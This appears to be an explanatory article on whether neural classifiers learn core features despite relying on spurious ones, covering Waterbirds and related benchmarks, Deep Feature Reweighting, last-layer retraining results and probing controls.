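# Do neural networks learn core features alongside the spurious ones they rely on?

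## Core features, spurious features and two ways a classifier can fail

An image classifier here is a neural network that learns to label pictures from examples labelled by people. The Waterbirds dataset was built to study what happens when those examples contain a misleading pattern. The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of land. A network that used only the background would label 95% of these pictures correctly, but it would label every gull in a forest as a landbird.

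Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created this pattern deliberately. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they cut each bird out of an existing photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Because they chose the backgrounds, they could remove the pattern from the test pictures, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

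The shape of the bird is a *core feature*, a property of the input that determines the label wherever people will use the model. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) states the difference in terms of probability. Let y be the label and a the value of the spurious feature, coded so that a = y when bird and background match. The core part of the input depends only on y and the spurious part only on a. The variables y and a are independent in the test data but not in the training data. The share of training examples with a = y is the *correlation strength*. It is 95% in Waterbirds, and a network can learn that the background is unreliable only from the other 5%. Whether a feature is spurious depends on where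 the model will be used. If all future pictures came from the same skewed source, the background would be good evidence for the label.

Standard training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), searches for the settings that minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Every example counts equally, so rare kinds of example count for little. To see how a model treats them, researchers divide the data into *groups*, each holding all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. The 4,795 training pictures of Waterbirds fall into four:

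| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Papers are not quite consistent about which Waterbirds group is smallest. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the group of 56, and the counts in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses Waterbirds, also agree with the table. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) prints the same four sizes, but its list of groups starts with waterbirds on water, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group.

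*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy the model reaches on any group. When Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to Waterbirds, the network scored 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. Guessing would give 50%. The network made no errors on the training pictures in any group, so it had fitted the 56 exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Worst-group accuracy also varies with training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% with the same type of network and different settings, so it is safer to compare results within one paper than between papers.

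### The feature extractor and the last layer

Most classifiers divide naturally into two parts. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) write the model as m = h ∘ e, where e acts first and h acts on its output. The *feature extractor* e is every layer but the last. It turns the picture x into a list of numbers, the vector z = e(x), called the *representation*. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer image network behind most of the Waterbirds results, z has 2,048 entries. The *last layer* h turns z into a score for each class.

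The last layer is linear, which means that it can only multiply each entry by a fixed weight and add up the results. With two classes one score is enough:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈ + c

A positive s means "waterbird" and a negative s means "landbird". *Logistic regression* is the usual way to choose the weights and the constant c. It converts the score into a probability of "waterbird", p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and finds the values that make the correct labels most probable across the examples. With more classes, each gets its own weighted sum, and a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Fitting a last layer to a frozen extractor is therefore an ordinary regression problem, which is far easier than training a network.

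Suppose, for illustration, that the representation had only two entries: z₁ for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and z₂ for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). A last layer with weights 1 and 3 gives a waterbird on land the score 1 − 3 = −2 and calls it a landbird. Weights 1 and 0 would get every picture right. Now suppose that the extractor had never computed z₁. A waterbird on land and a landbird on land would then have identical representations, and no weights could separate them. (In a real network a feature rarely has an entry to itself. It is spread over many, and the weighted sum picks out a direction among them.)

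### Not learned, or learned and given too little weight

The two versions of the example are the two failures with which the rest of the discussion is concerned. In a *feature-learning failure* the core feature is absent from the representation or too weak there to be of use. In a *feature-use failure* the core feature is there, but the prediction gives it too little weight. Poor worst-group accuracy does not tell them apart, since testing the whole network measures the extractor and the last layer together. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, posed the question in almost these terms and remarked that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested it directly. (A similar line runs between an agent that lacks a skill and one that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, which is known as goal misgeneralization.)

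Earlier work usually blamed poor robustness on the representation. Its remedies accordingly changed how the whole network was trained.

If the fault lies in the last layer, such remedies do more than necessary. It is enough to keep the extractor, collect a modest set of examples in which the background does not predict the bird, and fit 2,049 parameters by logistic regression. The examples need to be balanced because a last layer fitted to the old skewed data would likely rely on the background again. Kirichenko and colleagues call this procedure Deep Feature Reweighting.

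If the extractor has not learned the core features, retraining the last layer cannot fix the classifier. The earlier layers must change, through different data, a different starting point or a different objective. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds, uses a different objective. It trains the entire network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and it requires a group label for every training example. This takes more labelling and computation than retraining the last layer, and much of that extra work is unnecessary if the extractor had already learned the core features.

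Both failures can contribute to the same network's error. The network may represent a core feature only weakly, so that, for example, even the best possible last layer would classify 75% of the difficult cases correctly, while a network trained without the shortcut would reach 95%. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, observed the feature-learning failure in artificial tasks, where an easy feature made a more predictive one harder to recover.

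### Decodable, influential, decisive

"The network has learned the bird" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

- The feature is *decodable*: a simple classifier, linear unless stated otherwise, can predict it from the frozen representation.
- The feature *affects* the output: changing it and nothing else changes the scores.
- The feature *decides* the output when it conflicts with the spurious one.

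In the two-entry example with weights 1 and 3, the bird is decodable and affects the output. Swapping a landbird for a waterbird on the same land background raises the score from −4 to −2, but the predicted class stays the same because both scores are negative. With weights 0 and 3, the bird would still be decodable but would not affect the output.

Trained networks can behave much like the first of these cases. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network whose training set contained no exceptions, it rose from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The bird clearly affected the output of both networks. It was usually enough to determine the answer on a grey background, but often not when the background indicated the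 wrong class. They also found that the score for a full picture was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, as in the toy example. However, all these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so some of their ability to recognize birds may predate their training on Waterbirds.

The gap between decodability and influence can be wider than this. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a grid of patches, to count simple shapes. To measure influence, they copied a patch's internal values from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. To measure decodability, they fitted linear classifiers to the same values. In the final layers, the classifiers decoded the count from the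 object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the prediction. Copying them in the middle layers could change it, even though the classifiers decoded the count poorly there. This is one small network on an artificial task, and part of the result follows from the network's design, because the prediction comes from a separate summary position and late changes to the patches have little chance to reach it. In a classifier like ResNet-50, the representation e(x) feeds the last layer directly, so a decodable feature goes unused only if that layer's weights ignore it or cancel it out.

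Decodability can also mislead. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that classifiers fitted to the representations of sentence models recovered grammatical properties about equally well whether or not the models' task required them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such a classifier may also pick up something that merely correlates with its target. On Waterbirds, a decoder for bird type that was fitted and tested on the skewed pictures could score 95% from the background alone. To guard against such correlations, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reserves the term "strong decodability" for a decoder that still works, without refitting, on inputs altered to break them. It tests separately whether the model uses the signal. For Waterbirds, using pictures in which bird and background are independent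 provides a similar safeguard.

### The four benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets, which *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also names as the popular choices.

*CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, though only about a quarter of the women are blond.

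*MultiNLI* consists of pairs of sentences. The second may follow from the first (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. About three quarters of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, though most contradictions don't contain one.

In *CivilComments*, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not. The spurious feature is the mention of a gender, LGBT identity, race or religion, which occurs in 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the others. Izmailov and colleagues divide the comments into four groups, by label and by whether they mention any of eight identities. Kirichenko and colleagues evaluate on 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

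The table gives the accuracy of standard training. Sagawa and colleagues measured it for the first three datasets, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured it for CivilComments. The CivilComments accuracy is based on 16 groups, but the smallest group listed is from the four-group version. The image models are ResNet-50 and the text models are BERT, a language model first trained on books and Wikipedia.

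| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity | 92.1% | 55.6% |

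Some of these benchmarks test reliance on spurious features better than others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst group. A high value means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and CivilComments 1.00, but MultiNLI scored −0.15, which means the reweighted model did slightly worse. MultiNLI also failed another check, that benchmarks with similar values should rank repair methods similarly. A method's result on MultiNLI is therefore weaker evidence about spurious features than its result on the other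 three.

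## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is a test of what the network has learned as well as a repair. If the new last layer does well on every group, the frozen extractor must have supplied information that identifies the class without the shortcut. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) treat DFR as the case of last-layer retraining in which every group has the same number of held-out examples. Last-layer retraining in general can use any held-out data, however skewed. They attribute most of the benefit to the balance between groups.

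### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run each held-out example through the extractor once and store its representation.
3. Rescale every entry of the representation to have mean zero and standard deviation one over the held-out data.
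4. Build a balanced set. Keep all the examples of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
5. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The held-out examples normally come from the validation set, which researchers set aside for choosing training settings. The method requires group labels for the validation set but not for the much larger training set.

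The L1 penalty adds a cost for every weight that differs from zero. With labels coded as y = ±1, the new layer minimizes

Σ ln(1 + exp(−y(w·z + c))) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀₄₈|)

where the first sum runs over the balanced examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that do little to reduce the loss end up at exactly zero. This matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it holds about 500 pictures, while the representation has 2,048 entries, so an unpenalized regression has many ways to fit the 500 pictures and some of them will not work on new ones. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 87.7% on Waterbirds instead of 92.9%, and 86.0% on CelebA instead of 88.3%. The strength λ is the only setting to choose. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation set, pick the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half,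 and then refit on the whole set.

The ten repetitions make up for some of the data that balancing discards, because each one draws a different sample. MultiNLI has 82,462 validation pairs in six groups, but the smallest group has only 613, so each balanced set contains 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% on the worst group, and the average of three fits reached 88.6%. Because the layer is linear, averaging the weights of the ten classifiers gives the same result as averaging their scores, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) points out. That paper uses the ten-sample procedure as a baseline, but with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

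### Why balance changes the weights

The weights in the earlier two-entry example were arbitrary, but in practice they come from the training data. To see how, let the core entry c be the extractor's reading of the bird and the spurious entry s its reading of the background. The entries and the label y each take the values +1 and −1, and the two labels are equally common. In the training data, c matches the label 90% of the time and s matches it 95%. The two entries are independent given the label, so an error in one is no more likely when the other is wrong.

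Bayes' rule then gives the odds that y = +1. Observing c = +1 multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and observing c = −1 divides them by 9. For s the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of y = +1: (ln 9)c + (ln 19)s = 2.20c + 2.94s

With enough data, logistic regression will find this last layer, which has weights of 2.20 on c and 2.94 on s. When c and s disagree, the classifier always follows the background, because s has the larger weight. For example, when c = +1 and s = −1, the score is about −0.74, which corresponds to a probability of 9/28, or 32%, that y = +1. The classifier's accuracy is therefore 100% in the groups where the background matches the label and 0% in the groups where it doesn't, or 95% on the training distribution.

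In balanced data, s matches the label only half the time. Observing it multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5 = 1, so its weight becomes ln 1 = 0. The core entry is as reliable as before and keeps its weight of 2.20. Accuracy is 90% in every group. On the training distribution, accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, because the background was useful evidence there and the new layer gives it no weight.

The two failures are distinct because accuracy depends on which entry is more reliable in the training data before retraining, but only on the core entry afterward. If the background had matched the label in only 85% of the training data, its weight would have been ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the core entry would have outweighed it whenever the two disagreed, without any retraining. If the extractor had instead identified the bird correctly only 60% of the time, retraining on balanced data would have given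 60% accuracy in every group.

In real representations, the spurious feature does not always override the core one. A network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is well above zero even before any repair, probably because a clearly visible bird can outweigh a misleading background, though a half-hidden one cannot.

### Earlier methods and what DFR changed

Kang and colleagues had already retrained the last layer in 2019 for *long-tailed* classification, in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. They fitted a new last layer to the original training data but drew each class equally often. They also tried keeping the old layer and learning only one scaling factor for each class.

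Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) credit that work in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, and came closer to the present problem by asking whether the bias against rare groups lay in the representation layers or in the classification layer. The question had therefore received more attention than Rosenfeld and colleagues supposed a year later. One of their remedies was to freeze the extractor and retrain the classifier after removing examples from the dominant groups. The other kept the old classifier but changed the score at which it switches from one class to the other, with a separate threshold for each value of the spurious feature, so that value must be known for every new picture. Menon and colleagues found that such corrections could compete with methods that change the training of the whole network.

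DFR balances groups and not just classes, discards surplus examples, and uses held-out data. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with intermediate versions, all starting from standard training. In the table, "sampling" means picking a class or group at random and then an example from it, so that all the data remain available but rare examples recur many times. "Subsampling" means discarding examples until the groups are equal in size.

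| What the method refits | Data | Balancing | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | – | – | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| One factor per class | Training | Classes, sampling | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Last layer | Training | Classes, sampling | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Last layer | Training | Groups, sampling | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Last layer | Held-out | Groups, sampling | 89.2% | 67.7% |
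| Last layer (DFR variant) | Training | Groups, subsampling | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Last layer (DFR) | Held-out | Groups, subsampling | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Balancing the classes hardly helps on Waterbirds, since it leaves the link between bird and background in place. With sampling, switching from training data to held-out data adds about 12 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Subsampling then adds another 21 on CelebA but only 4 on Waterbirds, where the validation set is already fairly balanced. The DFR rows also include the L1 penalty and the averaging, so it is hard to say how much of these last gains comes from subsampling itself.

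One plausible reason held-out data works better is that a network fits its own training examples almost perfectly, including the exceptions. It therefore represents the waterbirds on land that it trained on differently from new ones. A last layer fitted to the training representations then has to classify somewhat different ones. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this shift when they plotted the minority groups' representations along the two main directions of variation. The shift disappeared when the extractor had never trained on those groups.

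### Results on the benchmarks

The Waterbirds network had recognized birds well against plain grey even when its training set contained no exceptions to the pairing of bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task and trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The bird can thus act as a shortcut just as the background can, and in both tasks the networks learned the core feature but did not use it reliably.

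Natural backgrounds can evidently disrupt the recognition of birds even when a network has never used them as a shortcut. A network trained only on birds against grey, which could not have learned anything from backgrounds, scored 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary pictures, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained on the usual skewed data. The gap in accuracy between grey and natural backgrounds is therefore not a clean measure of how much a network relies on the background as a shortcut.

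DFR avoids this difficulty because its test pictures keep their backgrounds. The next table compares its results with those of standard training and group DRO. As before, mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Benchmark | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Mean: standard | Mean: DFR | Mean: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
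| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 41 points while changing only the last layer. On each of the four benchmarks, its worst-group accuracy is within 3 points of group DRO's, and each method is ahead on two. If standard training had failed to learn the core features, group DRO should have had a clear advantage, because it trains every layer with group labels.

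The two methods use different information. Group DRO relies on group labels for the training set and uses the validation set only to choose settings, while DFR fits its last layer to the validation set. Spread Spurious Attribute is a closer match to DFR. It uses the validation labels to infer the missing group labels in the training set, then trains with both. Its accuracy on the four worst groups, in the order of the table, was 89.0%, 89.8%, 76.6% and 69.9%, which is also close to DFR's.

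Mean accuracy falls by 4 to 5 points on three of the benchmarks and by 0.7 on MultiNLI. It also fell in the two-feature example, and group DRO lowers it on all four benchmarks. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on where people will use the model. It would be a bad choice if future pictures had the same skew as the training set.

Two further experiments make it less likely that poor features caused the low worst-group accuracy. In the first, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before they retrained the last layer, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. A network's original accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how accurate a retrained last layer could be using the same features.

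In the other experiment, they removed the minority groups from the extractor's training data and used them only to fit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, from 66.0% to 73.0% on MultiNLI and from 8.4% to 66.5% on CivilComments. These extractors had learned usable core features without the examples where the shortcut fails. The earlier caveat about pretraining still applies, since ImageNet features alone perform fairly well on Waterbirds.

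A smaller test used coloured digits and a network that had not been pretrained. The network had to sort the digits into five classes, each with a typical colour, and the team varied how often colour matched class in training.

| Correlation strength | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
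| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Standard training reached 94.5% with no correlation, so up to a correlation strength of 95%, nearly all the lost accuracy came from the network failing to use what it had learned. Above 95%, retraining still recovered most of the accuracy, even from networks that got every picture in some group wrong, but a gap of 14 to 17 points remained. The shape of the digit had become harder to decode as fewer training pictures broke the correlation.

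These results also depend on having enough labelled exceptions for the retraining. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR, group DRO and several other methods on small datasets with very strong correlations, including in the validation set. This left so few minority examples that the choice of settings became unreliable. Methods that start from explanations of the model's decisions, for example by generating altered pictures that would change the prediction, generally did better than DFR and group DRO. A poor result from DFR under such conditions may mean only that there were too few examples to find the right weights.

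### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

Waterbirds contains a single, deliberate shortcut. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to use unintended ones, including backgrounds and surface texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to change a standard ResNet-50's reliance on both by retraining its last layer.

The background experiments used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. A last layer fitted to the ordinary pictures scored 92% on objects against black but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. After the layer was refitted to pictures with random backgrounds, the share of test pictures that the model assigned to the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%, so about three quarters of these errors remained. The share of predictions that stayed the same when only the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. A layer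 fitted to a mixture of ordinary and random-background pictures was about as stable (93.1%) and kept most of the original layer's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Reliance on texture was harder to reduce. Researchers measure it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Shape bias* is the share of these pictures that the model classifies by shape. People usually go by shape, but the standard ResNet-50 did so for only 21.4% of the pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which image processing has replaced the original textures, so that texture no longer indicates the class.

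| Training of the extractor | Data for the last layer | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary | Stylized (DFR) | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary | Both (DFR) | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Both | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Stylized | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Retraining only the last layer on stylized pictures gave a shape bias of 34.0%, while training every layer on them gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer thus closed about a fifth of the gap between the ordinary network and the fully trained one. The stylized set has 1.2 million pictures, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. The ordinary feature extractor seems to have represented shape in a form that a linear layer could only partly use, which makes this largely a failure of feature learning by the standard of the balanced benchmarks. But the last layer also has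 some effect on shape bias. Another ResNet-50, trained on both stylized and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, had a shape bias of only 20.5%, even though its features transferred better than the standard network's to another task that depends on shape.

A last layer can also fall short when the information it needs is present. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces this problem to the averaging step just before the last layer. A network such as ResNet-50 computes features at many positions in the picture, then averages them over all positions to form the representation. Suppose one entry of the representation responds both to feathers in the middle of the picture and to waves at the edge. Averaging merges the two responses into a single number, so the last layer can't use one without the other unless another entry lets it cancel the waves. The paper replaces the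 plain average with a weighted one and retrains those weights together with the last layer. The weights are applied before the positions are combined, while bird and background are still in different places.

### Giving the last layer access to the test domain

Rosenfeld and colleagues arrived at a similar view of standard training independently, with other datasets and another kind of change between training and use. They worked on *domain generalization*. A network trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings of the same kinds of object, and must then classify pictures from a domain it has never met, such as sketches. To find out whether the features or the linear classifier was at fault, they compared three ways of training a ResNet-50:

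- Train the whole network on the training domains only.
- Train the whole network on the training domains, freeze the extractor, and fit a new last layer with pictures from the test domain included.
- Train the whole network with pictures from the test domain included from the start.

They called any use of the test domain "cheating", because a real user would not have images from it. They never scored on the images they used for fitting.

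Giving the last layer access to the test domain raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. It should have helped little if the extractor had lacked the necessary features. Accuracy was usually close to that from giving the whole network access, and sometimes higher, though it was about 5 points lower on a few domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier with so many inputs could separate almost anything, whatever the features are. They trained the last layer with the same access to data, but on top of a network that was only pretrained and had never seen the training domains. Accuracy was much lower, so the useful features must have come from standard training on the other domains. The pattern persisted when they made the representation smaller, although the advantage over ordinary training shrank once they had removed a large part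 of it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' results with existing robustness methods fit the same explanation. Invariant risk minimization is a training objective that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. In earlier comparisons that trained the whole network, it scored well below standard training on parts of DomainNet, a large dataset with six domains. When Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier on frozen features instead, it beat standard training on five of the six domains. They also proposed DARE, a method that fits the last layer without labelled data from the test domain.

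This experiment leaves open what the useful features are. The new last layer was trained on labelled but unbalanced pictures from the test domain. If most sketches of dogs had thick outlines, the layer could have learned to use the outlines. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that a representation can be sufficient without corresponding to meaningful features. DFR's balanced data rule out this kind of shortcut, but only for the spurious feature that someone has labelled.

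## What a successful retraining does and does not show

A new last layer can classify every group well even if the network did not learn the core feature from the skewed training data. The feature may have been there before that training began, or the new layer may have learned the task from its own labelled examples. Where the network did learn the feature from the skewed data and then gave it too little weight, the retrained classifier may still rely partly on the shortcut.

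### Features that came from pretraining

Nearly all the networks in the benchmark experiments started from pretrained weights. To test how much this matters, Izmailov and colleagues took the ResNet-50 that most Waterbirds studies start from, which had been trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, and fitted a last layer to it using balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the extractor on Waterbirds. They repeated the comparison with larger image networks and with language models on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR in both conditions.

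| Benchmark | Network | Pretrained only | Pretrained, then trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | 94% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, training the extractor added under 5 points for ResNet-50 and almost nothing for ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning. Results on Waterbirds show that training on skewed data leaves an existing core feature largely intact, but they provide little evidence about whether such training can create one.

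MultiNLI gives better evidence on that point. Guessing among its three classes would score 33%, so the pretrained BERT models were barely better than chance until they trained on the skewed data. Pretraining was necessary too, since a BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4% after DFR. Training also made the spurious feature easier to decode. A balanced classifier for the presence of negation words improved from 69.9% to 83.6% on its worst group.

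MultiNLI, however, is also the benchmark on which Bell and colleagues found that discouraging the shortcut did not help, so it is a weak test of what happens when a strong shortcut competes with the core feature. CelebA, which scored best on their measure, falls in between. One pretrained network reached 88.3% on CelebA without training on it, against 92.2% for the best network that had. Pretraining cannot explain the coloured-digit result, because that network had none and retraining still worked well. But digits are much simpler than photographs or sentences.

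### What the new layer could learn by itself

Fitting a last layer is itself a form of learning from labelled examples. The same is true of fitting a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's representations to see whether they encode, say, grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's own learning, as it would if the probe learned to recognize a bird from the raw pixels of a photograph.

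One control is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights. The accuracy it reaches there can't come from the network's training. Hewitt and Liang added a second control, which keeps the network but changes the labels. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They define the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

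A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on grammar but made the probe much better at memorizing, which is a reason to prefer linear probes such as DFR's last layer. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, with little loss of accuracy on the real task. By the same reasoning, DFR's small retraining set is an advantage, because it gives the new layer less chance to learn a task that the representation does not already make easy.

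Low selectivity shows only that one cannot tell what the probe has exploited, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts it, not that the property is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language and that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve most of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that accuracy on the control task's random tags depends only on the probe. That accuracy dropped substantially when the language model's weights were random, so it also depends on how clearly the representation identifies each word.

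When DFR is applied to Waterbirds, the representation has more entries than there are retraining examples, so a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect score on the retraining pictures would therefore not be evidence of a core feature. Only accuracy on new pictures counts, and a classifier trained on random labels for individual pictures would score about 50% there. Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to beat because the same words recur in the test sentences. Its nearest equivalent for Waterbirds would be to give each bird *species* a random label. If a new layer could learn those labels well, its success on the real task might come from recognizing species one by one, even if the representation contained no general feature of waterbirds.

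The MultiNLI results above include a control. Izmailov and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear layer to balanced sets of the same few thousand sentence pairs, once before the extractor had trained on the task and once after. BERT-Base's accuracy was nearly twice as high after that training. If the new layer could have learned the task from its own examples, it should have done so both times. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same when they compared against a network that had only been pretrained. This control is uninformative on Waterbirds, because pretraining had already supplied most of what the layer needed.

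None of these controls can show that the original classifier *used* the feature, because a decodable feature need not affect the output. Suppose one entry of a representation is the sum of bird and background, z₁ = b + g, and another is the background alone, z₂ = g. An original last layer with weights 1 and 2 computes b + 3g, so the background determines the output whenever the two disagree. A retrained layer with weights 1 and −1 computes b, isolating the bird even though no single entry encodes it alone. Retraining would have worked equally well if the original weights had been 0 and 3, which ignore the bird. Such unused information may be left over from pretraining, or the layers may pass it along from the input.

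### Gains that come from balance

DFR fits a new last layer and uses balanced data to do so. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, separated the effects of these changes by refitting the layer on held-out data with different degrees of balance. The first row of the table shows networks trained in the standard way, but with balanced classes, on the training and held-out data combined.

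| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, data as they are | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New last layer, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

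Refitting the layer on unbalanced data did worse than the first row on three of the four benchmarks. Balancing the classes, which requires no group labels, was enough to match DFR on Waterbirds and nearly match it on CivilComments.

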